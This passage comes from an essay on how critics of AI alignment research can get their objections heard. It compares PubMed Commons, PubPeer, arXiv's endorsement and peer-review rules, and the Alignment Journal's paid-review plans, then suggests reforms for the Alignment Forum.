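Tatham's explanation is plausible, though he was one volunteer describing his own experience. The official notice acknowledged many worthwhile comments, and *PubMed Commons closure* (Teixeira da Silva, 2018) called the decision a step back for reviewing articles after publication. Neither source compared the comments with those on an open site, so it is unclear whether requiring a credential and a signature improved them.

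Readers also lost the ability to go straight from an article's abstract in PubMed to its comments. To see PubPeer's comments there, they would need to install a browser extension. Another reader had cited their own PubMed Commons comments in later papers and wanted to know whether the links would still work. A criticism kept in a download file is still public, but hardly anybody reading the article will see it. Forum readers can similarly miss an unpromoted LessWrong comment, though they can find it more easily.

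### PubPeer: comments without a name

PubPeer, which opened in 2012, lets anyone comment on published papers, without credentials and anonymously if they like. The site's moderators ask commenters to stick to facts that others can verify. Many comments point out duplicated or altered images.

PubPeer's best-known legal dispute began in 2014. The University of Mississippi had withdrawn a job offer to the cancer researcher Fazlul Sarkar after anonymous commenters questioned images in his papers. Sarkar blamed the comments and sued the commenters, and PubPeer refused to help him identify them. A Michigan appeals court sided with PubPeer in 2016. By then, an investigation at Wayne State University, where Sarkar had worked, had found misconduct, and journals retracted many of his papers. The commenters seem to have been right about a good deal, but Sarkar lost the job before the investigation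 was over, and an innocent researcher could have lost it in the same way.

In another case, anonymous commenters questioned images in papers by the neuroscientist Marc Tessier-Lavigne years before he resigned as president of Stanford in 2023. They could publish their objections, but for years nobody with the power to investigate did so. A panel began work only after Stanford's student newspaper reported the concerns. It found manipulated data in several of his papers, though it did not find that he had manipulated any himself, and he agreed to retract some of the papers.

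These cases became famous because the commenters had found real problems, so they don't show how often PubPeer's comments are right. One reader of the PubMed notice complained of torrents of anonymous comments on PubPeer, while another thought the site often useful but quite different from PubMed Commons.

Anonymity probably does least harm when readers can check the evidence. If a critic says that two images in a paper are identical, a reader can compare them, and it doesn't matter who noticed. The same goes for the statistician's objection if the data are public and others can rerun the test. But if a critic says only that a method never works in practice, readers need to know whether the critic has ever used it.

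LessWrong already offers some of the same protection because it allows pseudonyms. A junior researcher could use one to criticize a potential employer's article, but a new account would be subject to LessWrong's checks and limits on newcomers. Using an established account would avoid most of these but make the researcher easier to recognize.

### arXiv: newcomers need an endorser

Researchers have posted nearly three million manuscripts on arXiv, mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science, usually before peer review. They need an endorsement to post their first paper in a subject area.

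An arXiv endorser is someone who has posted a certain number of papers in the paper's subject area, all between three months and five years earlier. arXiv tells endorsers that they are not peer reviewers and needn't check whether the paper is correct. They should know the author or look at the paper, make sure it suits the subject area, and turn down anyone who doesn't know the basic facts of the field. arXiv's moderators can still reject the paper later.

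arXiv used to endorse most people automatically if they had an email address at a university or research institute. On 21 January 2026, it stopped accepting the address alone, in response to a rise in fraudulent submissions. In mathematics, according to *Math Endorsement*, an author with an institutional address may still be endorsed automatically if they have also claimed a paper that a co-author submitted. Other first-time authors have to find an endorser.

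arXiv recommends asking somebody you know, such as a thesis supervisor. Authors without such contacts can look up the papers they cite and see which of those authors are able to endorse them. For a critic, this may mean asking for help from the people whose work they are attacking. An endorser can properly approve a paper they think is wrong, because they are only supposed to judge whether it belongs. But it is an awkward favour to ask, and a refusal is private.

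The statistician could probably avoid this by asking a colleague in her department, but an independent researcher has fewer options. One complained in *Open Letter* (2026) that the system shuts out people like them, and suggested a provisional route in which arXiv would review the paper itself. The researcher says arXiv answered "we cannot make exceptions" without addressing the substance, even after they disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation. This is only the researcher's account, but the difficulty it describes follows from the rule.

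The rule does have two advantages over the Forum's. People can find out in advance who is qualified to endorse them, whereas Hase couldn't find out what would make him a member. A critic also needs only one endorsement for each area, rather than one for every contribution.

#### Opinion papers have to pass peer review first

For some critics, a 2025 change to arXiv's rules matters more than endorsement. Since 31 October of that year, arXiv's computer science section has considered review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them (*Attention Authors*, 2025). A review article surveys existing research, and a position paper argues for a view. Moderators previously accepted such papers at their discretion, according to *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*, a page from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's library.

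arXiv was trying to cope with the number of submissions. In a passage that HKUST Library quotes, it explained that language models had made papers fast and easy to write, especially papers with no new research results, and that computer science had seen a particularly large increase. Submissions to the whole archive passed 30,000 for the first time in March 2026, about twice as many as in 2020, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*.

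arXiv's rule treats critics differently depending on how they argue, though there is no sign that it was meant to discourage criticism. Suppose a company posts a new alignment experiment. If the statistician reanalyses the data and gets a different answer, she has a research result and can post it as soon as she has an endorsement. If her colleague argues from existing papers that the whole line of research relies on weak tests, that is probably a position paper or a review. A journal or conference would have to peer review and accept it first, which could take months, although the experiments it criticizes needed no peer review. The moderators would have to decide how to classify a study like Navaie's, which scored ten alignment papers on their use of outside checks and might count as either a research result or a review.

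The colleague could post the argument on LessWrong the same day, and alignment researchers might well read it there. Academics who don't visit the site would be less likely to see it.

In 2026 arXiv also introduced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain clear signs that they never checked text from a language model, such as a chatbot's offer to make further changes. After the ban, these authors can post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted. Position papers in computer science face nearly the same requirement, even when their authors have broken no rule. The Next Web pointed out that the ban will catch the most careless people but miss those who use a model to produce plausible but false claims, because detecting such claims takes peer review.

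### The Alignment Journal: paid reviewers

In 2026, a group of alignment researchers announced a journal meant to provide that kind of review. Its managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, argue in *An Alignment Journal* that online forums are fast but lack the certification and legitimacy of academic venues, and that trends and hype can decide which work gets attention. In a later plan, they added that forums lack depth and filtering, and that only the most popular posts tend to get deep expert review. Rohin Shah had a similar impression of the comments on the Forum and LessWrong. Riedel and MacKinlay have an obvious interest in finding a gap for their journal to fill, but their argument is supported by the long wait for a comment on the Forum that Vanessa Kosoy, now one of the journal's senior editors, experienced.

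The organizers had hoped to take the first submissions in April at the earliest. As of the last announcement, *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope*, they had begun inviting submissions of selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. There appears to be no public announcement yet that submissions are open to everyone or that the journal has published anything.

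The journal has close ties to the field. Its first four advisers were Geoffrey Irving; Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had worked on safety at OpenAI; and Marcus Hutter and Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind. It now has seven, including Paul Christiano and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician on OpenAI's safety team. Irving has left the UK AI Security Institute to co-found Resolution, a nonprofit that automates alignment research. The editorial board is more academic. At least four of its eight senior editors have university posts, among them professors at MIT and Stanford.

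#### Which criticism would it publish?

Critics could publish their own article in the journal. The editors want negative results, including refutations of published work and counterexamples to claimed guarantees. An article also has to improve people's understanding of intelligent systems and be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. A serious refutation could meet that standard, but a correction to one table probably couldn't.

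The rules at arXiv and the journal work out like this for different kinds of criticism:

| What the critic has written | arXiv's computer science section | Alignment Journal |
|---|---|---|
| A proof or new analysis that refutes a result | Can go up once the author has an endorsement | Welcome if it adds real insight |
| A repeat of someone's experiment | Can go up once the author has an endorsement | No plans to support these yet |
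| A position paper on the field's methods | Only after peer review elsewhere | Rejected without review unless it makes a strong technical or conceptual contribution |
| A survey of the field's weaknesses | Only after peer review elsewhere | Rejected without review unless it offers deep synthesis |
| A study of the field's effects on society | Can go up with an endorsement if it is new research | Unlikely to get a review at present |

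The journal also requires authors to post their manuscripts in a standard archive such as arXiv before submitting them. This would be circular for a position paper in computer science, because arXiv requires peer review before it accepts one. The editors make an exception for types of paper that the appropriate archive doesn't allow.

Ahmed and colleagues' study of the community's influence would have little chance of being published in this journal, at least for now. One reader asked whether the journal would take speculative philosophy, since most of the important questions about alignment are philosophical. An organizer answered that a new journal in a contested field could suffer if it seemed even slightly soft. This caution may protect the journal's reputation, but it excludes some of the people most likely to question the field's assumptions.

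Critics can also take part as reviewers. The journal will list manuscripts under review on its home page, and anyone can offer to review a particular one. The editors judge volunteers on their expertise. The statistician could volunteer to check an article's statistics before publication, when the author can still fix any errors.

#### Reviewers who write for readers

For each accepted article, one reviewer will write a public "reviewer abstract" of a few paragraphs, describing the article's strengths, weaknesses and likely readers. The organizers tried this at a 2025 alignment conference, where Daniel Herrmann wrote one for a decision theory paper by Abram Demski, who had helped design the Forum. Herrmann recommended the paper to people interested in the subject, but warned that the formalism was dense, the theorems relied on strong assumptions, and anyone hoping for surprising mathematics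 might find the proofs anticlimactic.

A non-specialist would learn more from such an abstract than from a karma score or a journal's acceptance of the paper. But the journal will publish these abstracts only for accepted papers, and authors who can't get a reviewer to change the text may withdraw the article, so the most damaging reviews will often stay private. On LessWrong, by contrast, an author can't remove a critic's objection by withdrawing an article from the Forum.

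Reviewers will be anonymous to the authors during the process. If the journal accepts the article, it will publish their names by default.

#### What payment might do

The organizers expect to pay most reviewers between $500 and $2,000. Under one possible formula, a reviewer would get $100 plus $20 a page, or double that for an excellent review. They would get another $100 for each week they finish ahead of a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, finished a week early, would pay $600 (100 + 400 + 100). An excellent one finished two weeks early, with the abstract, would pay $1,500 (2 × 500 + 200 + 300).

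There is little evidence that paying reviewers works. At the 2025 conference, the organizers offered up to $500 per reviewer. First reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer authors afterwards. The organizers couldn't tell how much of the early speed was due to the money rather than the conference's deadlines. When they described the trial, they hadn't yet paid or surveyed the reviewers.

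Payment could also weaken criticism if the wrong people judge the reviews. The organizers have suggested that editors, other reviewers or authors might decide which ones are excellent. Authors are a poor choice because they may resent harsh reviews, and reviewers would soon learn that favourable ones pay better. The organizers themselves recognized other risks. Editors might favour their friends, outsiders might see the scheme as a way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money, and some government employees and foreign students can't accept payment. The organizers plan to let such reviewers donate the fee instead, but admit that this is a weaker incentive.

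Readers of *An Alignment Journal* worried more about who would fund the journal. One asked what would happen if AI companies offered support because they expected the journal to make publishing tests of their models' capabilities more prestigious. An organizer replied that such money probably wasn't worth the risk of bias. The journal would need disclosures on every paper by a funder's employees and strict rules on conflicts of interest, and people would still be suspicious. The organizer considered personal donations from current or former employees of these companies more likely, but hadn't thought much about how to handle them.

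For now, two philanthropic funds, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, provide the money, and the company NTT Research provides in-kind support. This avoids relying on the companies whose models the articles may discuss. But both funds support AI safety, so a critic who thinks the whole field is misguided could wonder whether that view would be welcome.

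#### Machine reviewers

The editors intend to let authors and reviewers use language models freely, provided they take responsibility for the result. LessWrong's moderators are much stricter about machine-written text, but they deal with far more strangers. The journal may also give reviewers a machine-written report, but only after they have submitted their own, so that it doesn't influence their first opinion. The Forum's administrators have no similar safeguard against being influenced by LessWrong's scores.

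AAAI, a large AI conference, tried machine reviews on 22,977 papers for its 2026 meeting. Each paper got one clearly labelled review, without a score or a recommendation, for less than a dollar. In a survey with 5,834 responses, people rated the machine reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, with an especially large advantage in finding technical errors. The machine reviews were weaker at judging whether the work was new or important, and only 13.8% of reviewers said they had changed their evaluation because of one. An administrator who can't follow a technical objection could get a cheap second opinion this way, though AAAI tested reviews of whole papers, not assessments of single objections.

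### What would work in a small field?

Anonymity protects people less when there are few of them. If only five researchers know a method well enough to find a certain mistake, whoever made it can probably guess which of them wrote the comment. In a field with few employers and funders, the critic may also have more to lose. Tatham's fear of retribution could therefore be a bigger problem in alignment than in biomedicine, and a pseudonym would only partly solve it.

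A site can combine the credentials that PubMed Commons required with the anonymity that PubPeer allows. An editor at the Alignment Journal knows who a reviewer is and what they have published, while the author sees only the report. If a critic asked, the Forum's administrators could likewise check her record privately and label her comment as the work of, say, a published statistician. She would have to trust them not to reveal her name, and in a small field the administrators may well know the person she is criticizing.

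Paying outside experts is easier for a small site to afford. If the Forum's team paid an expert $200 to assess each objection that no administrator could judge, and two of these came in every week, the cost would be about $21,000 a year. That is a small fraction of the cost of the two or three full-time staff Habryka thought he would need to give feedback on everything. Someone would still have to find the experts. Habryka had trouble finding people he trusted to run the Forum, but checking a statistical test requires much less trust than deciding what the site's readers see.

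The journal's complaints procedure would be even easier to copy. The full board of senior editors hears appeals, and an adviser may act as ombudsman for complaints about the editors. Unlike the members of the Forum's board, these people are publicly named, so a rejected author knows whom to write to.

The Forum could also adapt arXiv's endorsement system. One or two members could vouch for an outsider, who could then comment directly without gaining the power to promote anyone else's work. A careless endorsement would let in only one person's poor comments. Well-connected people would still find it easiest to get endorsed, so critics without contacts would still need the review queue. The team would need a way to withdraw an endorsement, as arXiv can when someone breaks its rules, and some people would resent losing theirs.
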